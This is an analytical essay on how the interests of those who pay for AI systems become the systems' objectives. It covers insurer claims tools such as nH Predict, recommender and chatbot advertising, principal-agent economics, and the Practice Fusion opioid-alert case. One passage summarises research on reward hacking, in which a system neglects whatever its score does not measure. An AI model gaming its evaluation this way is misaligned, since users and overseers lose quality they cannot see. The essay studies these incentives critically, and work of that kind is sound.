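# How the Interests of Those Who Pay for AI Systems Become What the Systems Optimise

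## What does it mean for a payer's interest to become an AI system's objective?

Companies and hospitals use AI systems to make or guide decisions about people who did not choose the systems and do not pay for them. An insurer's software sorts patients' requests for treatment, and a social network's software picks the posts a reader sees. The organisation that pays often gains from one decision and loses from another, and that stake can shape what the system does.

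*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay) in June 2019. Software from naviHealth, which reviews such stays for insurers, used data on similar patients to project that this one would need 16.6 days. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The insurers that hire naviHealth receive a fixed sum per member and keep, within limits, what they do not spend.

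The match between forecast and denial proves little by itself, because denials would also fall near the forecast date if the tool accurately predicted when patients stop needing skilled care. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020, is now defending a lawsuit over the tool, nH Predict. In a declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a naviHealth executive swore that the tool helps staff decide when to review a stay and that only physicians deny coverage. Even if so, the forecast affects when someone next considers whether the insurer should stop paying.

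### Four roles

The payer funds an AI system or gains or loses by its decisions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, and it may also be the payer. The vendor builds or runs the system for the deployer. The user relies on the system or is subject to its decisions, so a doctor who reads an alert and the patient the doctor then treats are both users.

| Setting | Payer | Deployer | Vendor | User |
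| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance claims | Insurer | Insurer, or a firm it hires to review care | Maker of the claims tool | Patient, treating doctor |
| Hospital software | Hospital, or a drug maker that sponsors a feature | Hospital or clinic | Medical-records company | Doctor, patient |
| Social feed | Platform owner, advertisers | Platform | Usually the platform itself | Reader |
| Chatbot with advertising | Chatbot company, advertisers | Chatbot company | The same company, or a laboratory whose model it rents | Person who asks |

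One firm can hold several roles. naviHealth began as an outside contractor to UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, joined the same corporate group ten months later, and still serves other insurers. Like the payer, a nursing home that complains about insurers has a stake, because it usually gains from a longer stay.

### Four layers of an objective

In machine learning, "objective" usually means the quantity that training pushes up or down. Here it also covers whatever people in practice select a system to achieve, regardless of its stated purpose. They make that selection when they choose the label or reward used in training, the threshold for action, the rules and bonuses for staff who act on the output, and the measure managers use to decide whether to keep or drop a version.

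A predictive model learns to predict a quantity called a label, while a chatbot is trained to increase a score called a reward. Developers can rarely record the thing they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, every insurer has data on how many days of care patients received, but nobody has data on how many they needed. Some stays ended because the patient recovered and others because payment stopped. A model trained on both learns to predict when stays end, so its forecasts can reproduce the effects of the insurer's past denials.

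The threshold is the score at which a system switches from one action to another. In 2021 a committee at UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, considered a model that divided requests into those the company would approve automatically and those it would send to human review. According to staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the factors weighted in the model included a service's existing denial rate, its potential for fraud and waste, and the labour that an automatic approval would save. In early tests, reviews were faster and denials increased. In its minutes, the committee attributed the extra denials to evidence against the requests that the original reviews had missed. That may be right, in which case the extra denials were corrections. The committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to move some requests from automatic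 decision to review. The company had a financial reason to use each route, since automatic approval saved on reviewers' salaries but committed it to paying for treatment that a reviewer might have denied.

Staff rules matter because software often doesn't make the final decision. At naviHealth, a care coordinator, typically a nurse or therapist, may approve a continued stay but may not deny one, and refers doubtful cases to a physician. UnitedHealth Group argued that the coordinators' performance measures were therefore irrelevant to denials, and offered documents to show that it did not pay physicians by the number or share of requests they denied. But a coordinator whose manager monitors average length of stay has a reason to refer more cases, and to refer them sooner.

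The measure a company uses to decide whether to release a system determines which version it keeps. CVS, another large insurer, tested a model for hospital and rehabilitation admissions that its developers had built to "Maximize Approvals". By the Senate staff's account, the tests showed that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. In March 2022 CVS also set aside a plan to require fewer advance approvals, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The staff worked for the subcommittee's majority and chose these passages from more than 280,000 pages in a critical inquiry. CVS has consistently said that its software could not issue final denials. Still, a company that judges versions by savings can end up with a system that optimises for savings even if no engineer trained it to do so.

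It follows that a neutral model can sit inside an objective that serves the payer. Take an invented insurer with 10,000 requests and a model that estimates, without bias, how likely each request is to meet the coverage rules. The number of denials is

requests × share sent to review × share of reviewed requests that staff deny.

If the insurer reviews 30 percent of requests and staff deny a fifth of those, it denies 600. Suppose it then raises the score needed for automatic approval, so that 40 percent go to review. It also tells staff to deny any request with incomplete paperwork, and they now deny a quarter of the requests they review. Denials rise to 1,000, but the model has not changed, so an audit of its accuracy would not detect the new policy. The model rated the added requests as more likely to qualify than those already under review, so a higher denial rate among them would need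 explaining.

A magistrate judge made similar distinctions in the lawsuit over nH Predict, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. On 9 March 2026, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's development goals, the savings the company projected from buying naviHealth to handle these claims, how it evaluates and pays coordinators and physicians, and its internal AI Review Board. The judge refused the patients' request for the tool's data, rules and source code, so they will learn more about the incentives around the model than about the model itself. The judge ruled only on relevance and did not find that nH Predict denied anyone care. The court was still moving pre-trial deadlines on 1 September 2026.

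### How American health insurance pays

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals and doctors directly under set fee schedules. Under this fee-for-service system, providers earn revenue from each additional covered service, so they have a financial interest in providing more.

Medicare Advantage reverses the incentive. Private plans receive a fixed sum per member to provide the same benefits, and in 2025 they covered 55 percent of eligible people, according to *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025), a primer from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. A plan bids an amount for an average member, and the government compares the bid with a local benchmark. A plan that bids $900 a month against a benchmark of $1,000 receives the $900 plus 50 to 70 percent of the difference, depending on its quality rating,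 and must use the extra to add benefits or lower charges. The government then adjusts the payment for each member's age, diagnoses and other characteristics. Once the rate is set, another week of rehabilitation raises the plan's costs but not its income for that month. A plan can gain by spending less on care or by recording more diagnoses.

The first kind of gain is limited because plans must spend at least 85 percent of revenue on covered services, as the health-policy research group KFF explains in *How Medicare Pays Medicare Advantage Plans* (2025). On $1,000 of revenue, a plan that already spends $900 on services can keep at most another $50 by cutting them. But the minimum applies to total spending on services, including extra benefits such as dental care. A plan can therefore spend less on rehabilitation and more on dentistry, which may attract new members, and still comply.

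Staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated from 2022 data for traditional Medicare that a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 on average, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Private plans negotiate their own prices, so the difference of roughly $12,700 is only a guide to what they save by sending a patient home.

Plans control such spending mainly through prior authorization, which requires the insurer to approve a treatment beforehand if it is to be covered. When the insurer repeats the check during a stay, as in the 2019 case, the industry calls it a continued-stay review. Traditional Medicare mostly examines claims after treatment, although in January 2026 the government began a trial of technology-assisted prior authorization for selected services in six states, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made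 Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

After a denial, the patient can pay for the care, go without it or appeal. An appeal against a refused authorization goes first to the insurer, then to an independent reviewer that the government hires, then to an administrative hearing, an appeals council and a federal court. Separate Medicare contractors hear appeals when a plan ends coverage during a nursing stay. If the patient wins, the plan can still review the stay again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which campaigns for patients, relays a nursing-home executive's account of helping residents appeal up to 12 times and win every time.

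Few people appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent, according to a KFF analysis reported by the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers or reviewers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of those. This means about 380,000 of roughly 470,000 appeals succeeded at least in part, while nobody contested about 3.6 million denials. The reversal rate can't be applied to those 3.6 million, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A high denial rate also does not show a profit motive, since traditional Medicare, which has no shareholders, denied 22.5 percent of its far smaller number of requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard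 requests in 2025 and reversed 67 percent of appealed denials, but those figures come from different data and do not show a trend.

Appeals also create incentives for insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities. Patients appealed 18 percent of these refusals and won 95 percent of the appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). KFF asks whether insurers routinely refuse care that they should cover. It also suggests that insurers may reverse refusals on appeal because losing before the independent reviewer would lower their quality ratings, which affect what the government pays them.

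### The test

A payer's interest has become part of an AI system's objective when the payer benefits, the system's behaviour shifts towards that benefit, and users are not told.

It is usually easy to show that a payer gains from what a system does, but this means little alone, since almost every organisation gains from something its software does. It is harder to show that the payer's interest shifted the system's behaviour, because that requires a comparison with what the system would do if the payer had no stake in the result. That difference is payer influence, and nobody observes it directly, so investigators look for substitutes, such as behaviour before and after a change. UnitedHealth's plans first used nH Predict in July 2019, but the Minnesota judge ordered documents going back to January 2017, reasoning that a change in practice could be circumstantial evidence.

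Users need to know that the payer's gain helped determine what the software does, not just that the software exists. UnitedHealth's coverage documents told members that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions on care, and the remaining claims in the lawsuit depend on whether the company did what those documents said.

Ordinary error fails the test because it does not consistently favour the payer. A faulty model should wrongly approve some requests and wrongly refuse others. That changes when a company looks for only one kind of error. CVS counted "Mistake" approvals, meaning requests that its model approved but the company thought should be denied. A company that corrects those and never looks for mistaken denials will shift its system's decisions in its own favour, even if each correction is sound.

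Fraud requires deception, such as billing the government for an illness the patient does not have. KFF points out that a diagnosis without support in the medical record may be fraud or merely poor documentation. Payers can influence a system without anyone making a false statement, since each denial in the invented example above could cite a real rule.

Openly declared cost control meets the first two conditions but not the third. Medicare's rules let plans require prior authorization, and a person choosing a plan can find out whether it does. The difficult cases arise within such programmes, when the insurer announces the requirement but does not disclose the threshold, the staff targets or the savings it used to judge the software.

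Meeting the test does not show that anyone came to harm. A payer's interest sometimes matches the public's, most plainly when it stops useless treatment, which costs money and can injure the patient. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff, despite their criticism, cite studies in which Medicare Advantage members received less care after leaving hospital and did as well as other patients or better. They also cite a federal review of denials from 2019, which found that 13 percent of the refused requests in its sample should have been approved, so most of the refusals did not break the coverage rules. Taxpayers may not share in the savings, because refusing a useless treatment can save the insurer money without lowering the government's bill for that year. MedPAC estimates, in figures reported by KFF, that the government paid Medicare Advantage plans 20 percent more in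 2025 than the same members would have cost in traditional Medicare, a difference of $84 billion.

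## How does payment reach what a system optimises?

Economists studied how payment shapes decisions long before companies used software to make them. They call whoever pays for work the principal and whoever does it the agent. The principal can rarely see everything the agent does, so pay depends on what the principal can record.

### Paying for the part someone can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers have limited time, so this pay scheme draws them towards the basic skills that tests cover and away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

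In symbols, B₁ is what the principal gains from one more unit of measured work, and B₂ the gain from one more unit of unmeasured work. C is the agent's cost of effort. C₁₂ is how much more the next unit of one task costs the agent after an extra unit of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of unmeasured work rises as the agent does more of it. If the measure contains no random error, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

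α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds are worth 1 to the principal and the agent drops half a unit for each unit gained, the best bonus is 0.5. If the unmeasured work is worth 3 instead, the best bonus is −0.5, so the principal would do best to penalise the measured work. Random error shrinks the bonus further when the agent dislikes risk. The full formula divides the expression by 1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂), where r is the agent's risk aversion, σ₁² is the variance of the error, and C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for measured work.

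Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't easily measure care or good advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without care is worthless, that the builder can shift attention freely between care and speed, and that the builder will work up to a point without a bonus. Under these assumptions, any bonus for speed leads the builder to attend only to speed, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour speed over care and follows the owner's instructions.

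Insurers record what care costs but not how much care patients needed, so developers who tune a system to the available data will tend to favour the payer.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI. In its model, an answer has many aspects, and the developer scores only some of them. The system behaves as if a scored aspect had weight λr + (1−λ)v and an unscored one had weight (1−λ)v, where v is the aspect's true importance, r is its weight in the score, and λ is the degree to which the score drives behaviour. For example, two aspects might be equally important (v = 1 for both) but only one of them scored (r = 1), with λ = 0.5. If the quality of each aspect grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 80 percent of its effort into the scored aspect, and total quality is about 5 percent lower than with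 an equal split.

Wang and Huang prove that such a system neglects the aspects nobody scores, and they call this distortion inevitable. Much of that conclusion follows from their assumption that the score rewards some aspects and not others, so the practical question is how large λ is. The builder's fixed fee has no obvious equivalent in machine learning, because a model with no training target learns nothing.

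### One system, several payers

Many systems have more than one payer. A platform can have thousands of advertisers, and a claims vendor can serve several insurers. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses cases where several principals try, without coordinating, to influence the same agent, such as a broker who sells for competing manufacturers. Each principal offers payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent cares only about the total payment.

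If J principals make the offers y¹, …, yᴶ, the agent responds to their sum, y. Any principal can cancel the others' offers by offering the opposite and then add whatever total it prefers. In equilibrium, no principal can gain by changing its own offer alone, so y must have the lowest expected payment, π·y, of all totals that lead the agent to choose the same action, where π lists the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The action may still be poor for the principals. Under conditions that Bernheim and Whinston set out, the agent works too little, because each principal weighs only 1/J of the gain from more effort against the full extra cost.

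Since only the sum matters, offers of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as a single offer of 6. Someone who sees only the agent's behaviour can't tell who paid for it.

Their companion paper, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), covers a decision-maker who takes offers for each possible action. The decision-maker picks the action s that maximises

f₁(s) + … + f_M(s) − d(s),

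where fᵢ(s) is the offer from bidder i and d(s) is the decision-maker's own cost. If each bidder's offers reflect how much more it values one action than another, the result is the best one for the bidders and the decision-maker together. Other equilibria can be worse. In one of the paper's examples, two bidders compete for an object that is worth 12 when they split it and 8 when one of them takes it all. In one equilibrium a single bidder takes everything, and the seller collects 7. In an equilibrium with the efficient split, the seller collects only 3, so a seller may prefer the wasteful result.

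"Best" here does not count the interests of anyone who makes no offer. Suppose that recommending an expensive loan is worth 4 to a lender and 3 to a shop, and costs the borrower 9. The lender, the shop and the platform can share a gain of 7, although the four parties together lose 2. The borrower's loss affects the recommendation only if it raises d(s), for example because the platform expects unhappy borrowers to leave.

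### A weight on the payer's gain

A simpler model puts all the payers' gains into one number, P, and the user's benefit into another, U. The system picks the option with the highest value of

(1−w)U + wP,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the payer's weight. Option A gives the user 10 and the payer nothing. Option B gives the user 8 and the payer 5. A scores 10 − 10w and B scores 8 − 3w, so the system switches to B once w exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. The user then loses 2.

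The switching point is the user's loss divided by the sum of the user's loss and the payer's gain. If B gave the payer 50 instead of 5, the system would switch at 2/52, or about 0.04. A small weight is therefore enough to change the system's choice when the payer has much more at stake than the user. The change is also abrupt. In the original example, raising w from 0.10 to 0.25 has no effect on the choice, but raising it from 0.28 to 0.29 makes the system switch to B, and the user loses the full 2.

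A user who sees only B cannot work out w. Even someone who knew all four numbers could conclude only that w is at least 2/7. Most users don't know that A existed or what the payer earns. As far as they can tell, B could equally have come from a system that had no A to offer, one that misjudged A, or one that ignores users altogether.

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a weighted objective of this kind into a simulated chatbot. The chatbot recommends lunch in a food court where a burger chain and a Thai restaurant pay for influence. The platform sets how strongly the chatbot promotes each one, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly promotional). Language models stand in for the restaurants and for five invented customers, and score the answers.

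| User's weight (each restaurant has 1) | Equivalent w | Strength chosen for burger chain, Thai restaurant | Average user score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 4, 4 | 60.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2, 2 | 63.77 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2, 4 | 65.62 |

The differences are modest and based on five invented customers. But the settings that served users best and worst both promoted the Thai restaurant at full strength, so an enthusiastic recommendation is little evidence of the weight behind it.

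### The routes

Few companies need to write w into code. They can effectively change it through the label, the threshold, staff targets, contracts, paid influence on the output, and which version they choose to keep.

A label can include the payer's gain without anyone noticing. For example, the cost of past care reflects both how ill people were and what someone agreed to pay for. Suppose developers want to predict U, but their records contain U + 0.4P. A system that maximises this label scores A and B equally, at 10 each. If the weight on P were any higher than 0.4, the system would choose B.

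The threshold for approving a request depends on how much weight the company gives each kind of error. Let a be the loss from approving a request that does not qualify, and h the harm from refusing one that does. Approving every request whose probability of qualifying exceeds a/(a + h) minimises the total expected loss. If a and h are equal, the threshold is 0.5. An insurer that counts only a quarter of the harm to patients will instead set it at 0.8, and its system will refuse requests whose probability of qualifying is between 0.5 and 0.8.

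Online shops use a different kind of threshold. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes a method that moves the most profitable items up a list ranked by predicted relevance, as long as their relevance is above a set minimum. Lowering the minimum has the same effect as raising w. An early proposal of this kind, *Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (2009), reported that a seller could earn about 22 percent more by letting recommendations deviate 10 percent from the usual ones.

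Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis applies to staff targets, because the average length of stay among a coordinator's patients is easy to measure but the patients' readiness to go home is not. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise employers to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. By that reasoning, whoever judges a patient's readiness should not also be held responsible for the length of stay.

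Contract terms can give a company a financial interest in what its system decides, even when nobody pays for a particular decision. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) notes that shopping sites charge sellers a share of the price. At 10 percent, a site earns $6 on $60 headphones and $20 on a $200 pair. If the site trains its search engine to raise revenue, the engine will tend to favour expensive headphones, even though no manufacturer has paid for a higher ranking. A claims vendor that keeps a share of what insurers save has a similar interest in claims being refused.

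Paid placement and hidden instructions change the output without changing the model. A chatbot's operator can put hidden text ahead of the user's question, such as a request to mention a sponsor, and can change that text at any time. Liu and colleagues propose that platforms recalculate their promotion settings hourly or daily, so an audit of the model alone would miss those settings.

### Drift without intent

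The choice among versions can favour the payer even when everyone means well. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a system, finds that users like them equally, and keeps the most profitable. If the payer's gain varies by chance from version to version, independently and following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the version kept will on average earn the payer 1.54σ more than the mean.

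Gains add up across rounds only if each new set of ten consists of variations on the last winner, with the same spread and independent of earlier sets, and if earlier gains persist. Ten rounds then bring 15.4σ. If the company instead draws every set from one fixed pool of designs, ten rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 100, a gain of only about 2.5σ. Errors in measuring profit also slow the drift, because some designs win by luck. When the errors vary as much as the true differences do, the gain falls to about 1.09σ per round. Real products also run out of profitable changes, so 15.4σ is roughly an upper limit.

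Choosing the most profitable version does users no harm if the versions are equally good for them, but a company knows only that its tests found no difference. Suppose the versions also differ in how often people regret a purchase, which the tests don't measure, and that regret has a correlation of 0.3 with profit. Picking the most profitable of ten versions then raises regret by an average of 0.46 standard deviations per round.

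### When past refusals become training data

Once a system is in use, its decisions change the records on which developers train the next version. Suppose an insurer's patients all need 20 days of rehabilitation, and its model forecasts the average stay in last year's records, which is also 20 days. The insurer ends coverage at 90 percent of the forecast, or 18 days. Half the patients appeal or pay for themselves, and stay the full 20 days. The other half go home when coverage ends.

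In the first year the second group leaves after 18 days, and the average stay falls to 19. The retrained model forecasts 19 days, so coverage ends after 17.1 days and the average falls to 18.55. The forecast settles at about 18.2 days, where it matches the average stay. A test against the insurer's own records would find no bias in the model, although every patient still needs 20 days.

The patients whose stays the insurer does not cut keep the forecast from falling further. If the insurer cut every stay to 90 percent of the forecast, the forecast would drop by a tenth each year indefinitely. Appeals correct few of the records because few patients appeal. A developer who treats every uncontested denial as correct would teach the model that most refused care was unnecessary.

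Training only on stays that the insurer didn't shorten would break the loop but could create another bias, since sicker patients may be more likely to appeal. A better remedy is to exempt a random sample of patients from early cut-offs and train on their records, though the insurer would then pay for any unnecessary days. Even those records can overstate how long patients need to stay if nursing homes keep them too long.

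### What pushes back

Even a payer that cares only about its own money may prefer option A. Option B brings it 5 now, but the payer may then lose customers, be sued, or have to pay for treating a patient who gets worse. The payer will choose A if the expected losses from B exceed 5.

Suppose B adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing a customer worth 100 and brings a 1 percent chance of a judgment that costs 100. It also leads to later care that costs 3, which the payer must cover if the person is still a member. If 50 percent of members stay, the payer's expected losses from B are 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, and it chooses B. If 80 percent stay, the losses rise to 5.4, and it chooses A.

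Repeat custom restrains sellers most when customers can judge what they received. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a review of the field, warns that shops may lose loyal customers who find the recommendations too biased. The option not to buy also sets a limit. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017) simulated shoppers whose chance of buying falls quickly as recommendations become less relevant. Profit peaked at an intermediate setting, so a shop could go too far in favouring profitable items. But every profit-seeking setting shown earned more than recommending the most relevant items, so the shoppers' freedom to refuse reduced the tilt toward profit without removing it.

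Through reputation, that pressure also comes from people who have not yet dealt with the company, if earlier customers noticed something and told others. But a patient whose rehabilitation ends a week early may recover slowly and never learn whether another week would have helped.

Competition between platforms also depends on checking their claims. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a software assistant that compares offers from rival platforms on a user's behalf. Platforms can exaggerate how well an item suits the user, and the assistant learns the true fit only for items the user takes. If the assistant keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match, so the assistant in effect picks at random.

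An assistant that keeps such records, and discounts each platform's claims accordingly, can protect the user. Zheng and colleagues prove that exaggeration then costs the user on average at most

nΨ/T + δ/(2ν),

where n is the number of platforms, T the number of purchases, Ψ the checking that one platform's record requires, δ how much a platform's exaggeration varies, and ν the randomness in the assistant's choices. More purchases reduce the first term, while more platforms increase it.

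Access to more platforms can therefore hurt users at first. Suppose a user's original platform always delivers a value of 0.5, one rival delivers 1, eight others deliver 0, and all of them claim 1. Over the first five purchases, the user averages at most 0.3 and would have done better staying with the original platform. In a test with Amazon data, record-keeping helped correct exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than on their original platform. Someone who needs rehabilitation once in a lifetime cannot build up a record.

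Users may do better by combining advisers than by choosing among them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) compared human answers with those of several AI personas, and found that the best weighted mix of the personas' preferences matched people substantially better than any single persona. Whether combining advisers also offsets payers' influence depends on how the payers' interests differ. The biases can cancel if one chatbot favours the burger chain and another favours the Thai restaurant, but if both earn a percentage of the bill, both favour expensive meals, and so will any average of the two.

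Liability makes harm expensive when the injured person can find out what happened and has a legal claim. Lawyers and some financial advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the client's interests first. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), that duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers do owe users loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches it even if nobody is harmed. On this view, a company that corrects a chatbot's flattery but still profits from longer conversations has not solved the problem, because the same conflict will affect its next design decision. In the model above, the company has replaced one B with an A without changing w.

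Later costs put pressure on a payer even when customers don't notice the harm, because the bill for a readmission arrives whether or not the patient blames the early discharge. This pressure is strongest on a payer that covers people for life. It is weaker on an insurer whose members can switch plans each year, and it disappears when the harm falls on family members who provide unpaid care.

### What a user can still learn from a biased system

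A user who knows about the bias can try to correct for it. A shopper who expects a site to push expensive headphones might ask for something cheaper than they want. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* points out that the site may anticipate this and interpret the request accordingly.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a number and a listener who acts on the adviser's report, each anticipating how the other will behave. If their interests differ, the adviser can credibly reveal only a range that contains the number.

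In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to machine learning with the roles reversed. The user holds private data and decides what to report, and the system learns from the report. The user wants a result that is higher by an amount b than the one the system optimises for. If the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, they prove that the report can influence the system only if b is below 1/4; otherwise, the system does best to ignore it.

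The mathematics depends only on the gap between the choices the two sides prefer, so it also covers a biased system that advises a user. Suppose the system's objective is best met when the user's choice is 0.1 too high. The system can credibly report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". A user who hears "below" chooses the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above" chooses 0.65. If the true value is exactly 0.3, the best choice for the system's objective is 0.4, halfway between the two, so the system gains nothing by lying. With a bias of 0.05, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47. The higher ranges are wider and less informative because the system always has an incentive to exaggerate upwards.

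Communication can convey more information when a decision has several dimensions. A shop that earns a percentage of the price disagrees with its customer about how much to spend, but has no reason to mislead the customer about size or colour. Aryal and colleagues prove that if the possible values spread evenly in all directions around their average, communication can still have some influence however large the bias. If the disputed part is also statistically independent of the rest, the user can convey the rest exactly and be vague only about the disputed part. For arbitrary distributions, finding the best report is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

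In experiments with data on credit, school admissions, loans and a census, the calculated reports gave users better average results than reports the system ignored when the researchers varied only the bias. Many of the gains were small compared with their variation between trials. When the researchers added noise to the learning process, the calculated reports left users in the census experiment worse off on average.

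The proofs assume that both sides know b. A shopper who doesn't know the site's commission can't tell whether b is 0.1 or 0.3, so they don't know whether to use the advice or ignore it.

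## Has a payer ever been shown to have designed a clinical tool to sell its product?

At least one has. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that makes medical-records software, admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer to build an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more of the manufacturer's drugs. Prosecutors at first called the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", but it was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Practice Fusion accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true and agreed not to contradict it, so its contents are admissions rather than allegations.

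Practice Fusion generally gave its software to doctors for free, and tens of thousands used it. Much of the company's money came from drug makers, which paid for advertising and for clinical decision support alerts. These alerts appear in a patient's record during a visit and suggest a test, a question or a form to complete. In the roles set out earlier, Purdue was the payer, Practice Fusion the vendor, and the medical practice the deployer.

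### From screening patients to selling opioids

The two companies began talking in autumn 2013. Early on, they considered using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but they dropped the idea. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a salesperson that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had "legal implications" that a banner advertisement did not.

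By March 2015 Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors were wary of high doses. Practice Fusion offered an alert "based on" the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. These drugs act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release opioids, but they earned Purdue more. The alert would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release ones.

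In April 2015 Practice Fusion's staff estimated that Purdue would gain 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The proposal included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After the September presentation, a Practice Fusion employee reported that Purdue's product managers had no interest in the study and that "for them, this was all about marketing."

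The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, a total of $959,700. The forecast revenue was about 9 to 12 times that. In the contract, both companies promised to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue-specific product.

Purdue gave up little under that promise. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so an alert promoting the whole class would mostly benefit Purdue without naming its drugs. Notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for extended-release opioids in general and Purdue's in particular, with the word "APPROPRIATELY" in capitals. In May a Practice Fusion employee observed that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

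Purdue's marketing staff also edited the alert. On 29 January 2016 Purdue's director of e-marketing proposed a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid. The director expected the box to make doctors reconsider whether the patient needed a change of treatment. Five days later Practice Fusion sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

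### What doctors saw

The software began showing the alerts on 6 July 2016. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted doctors for a follow-up plan if the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

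To write the plan, the doctor chose from a menu of nine options in alphabetical order. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" appeared between non-drug treatments such as physical therapy and an entry for "Pain resolved". The menu was biased because it gave equal standing to treatments that medical guidance ranked, even though it did not recommend opioids over physical therapy.

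The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had published such guidance on 15 March 2016. Staff at both companies read it while designing the alert.

| CDC guideline | The alert |
| --- | --- |
| Prefer non-drug and non-opioid treatments for chronic pain | Listed opioids on equal footing with them |
| Start opioid treatment with immediate-release drugs | Offered extended-release drugs to patients who had never taken opioids |
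| Reserve extended-release drugs for severe, continuous pain | Offered them to patients with milder pain, or with separate complaints of acute pain |

A patient who reported 4 out of 10 for a sprained ankle and again, weeks later, for a toothache could trigger the third alert.

Purdue asked for a menu based on the treatments in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about opioid abuse, with opioids added. The article had warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. It listed extended-release drugs as a risk factor for overdose, and it included safeguards such as urine tests and questionnaires to identify patients with a substance-use disorder. The companies used the treatments but left out the safeguards, including the kind of screening they had discussed in 2013.

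The guideline gives a fair idea of what the alert would have contained if Purdue had had no stake in it, and the emails show who asked for something else. Together they are direct evidence that Purdue's money changed the software. It is harder to establish whether the software then changed what doctors prescribed.

### Did the alert increase prescribing?

The alerts appeared more than 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. In the first five months, they reached 97,000 healthcare providers during 21 million visits. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not.

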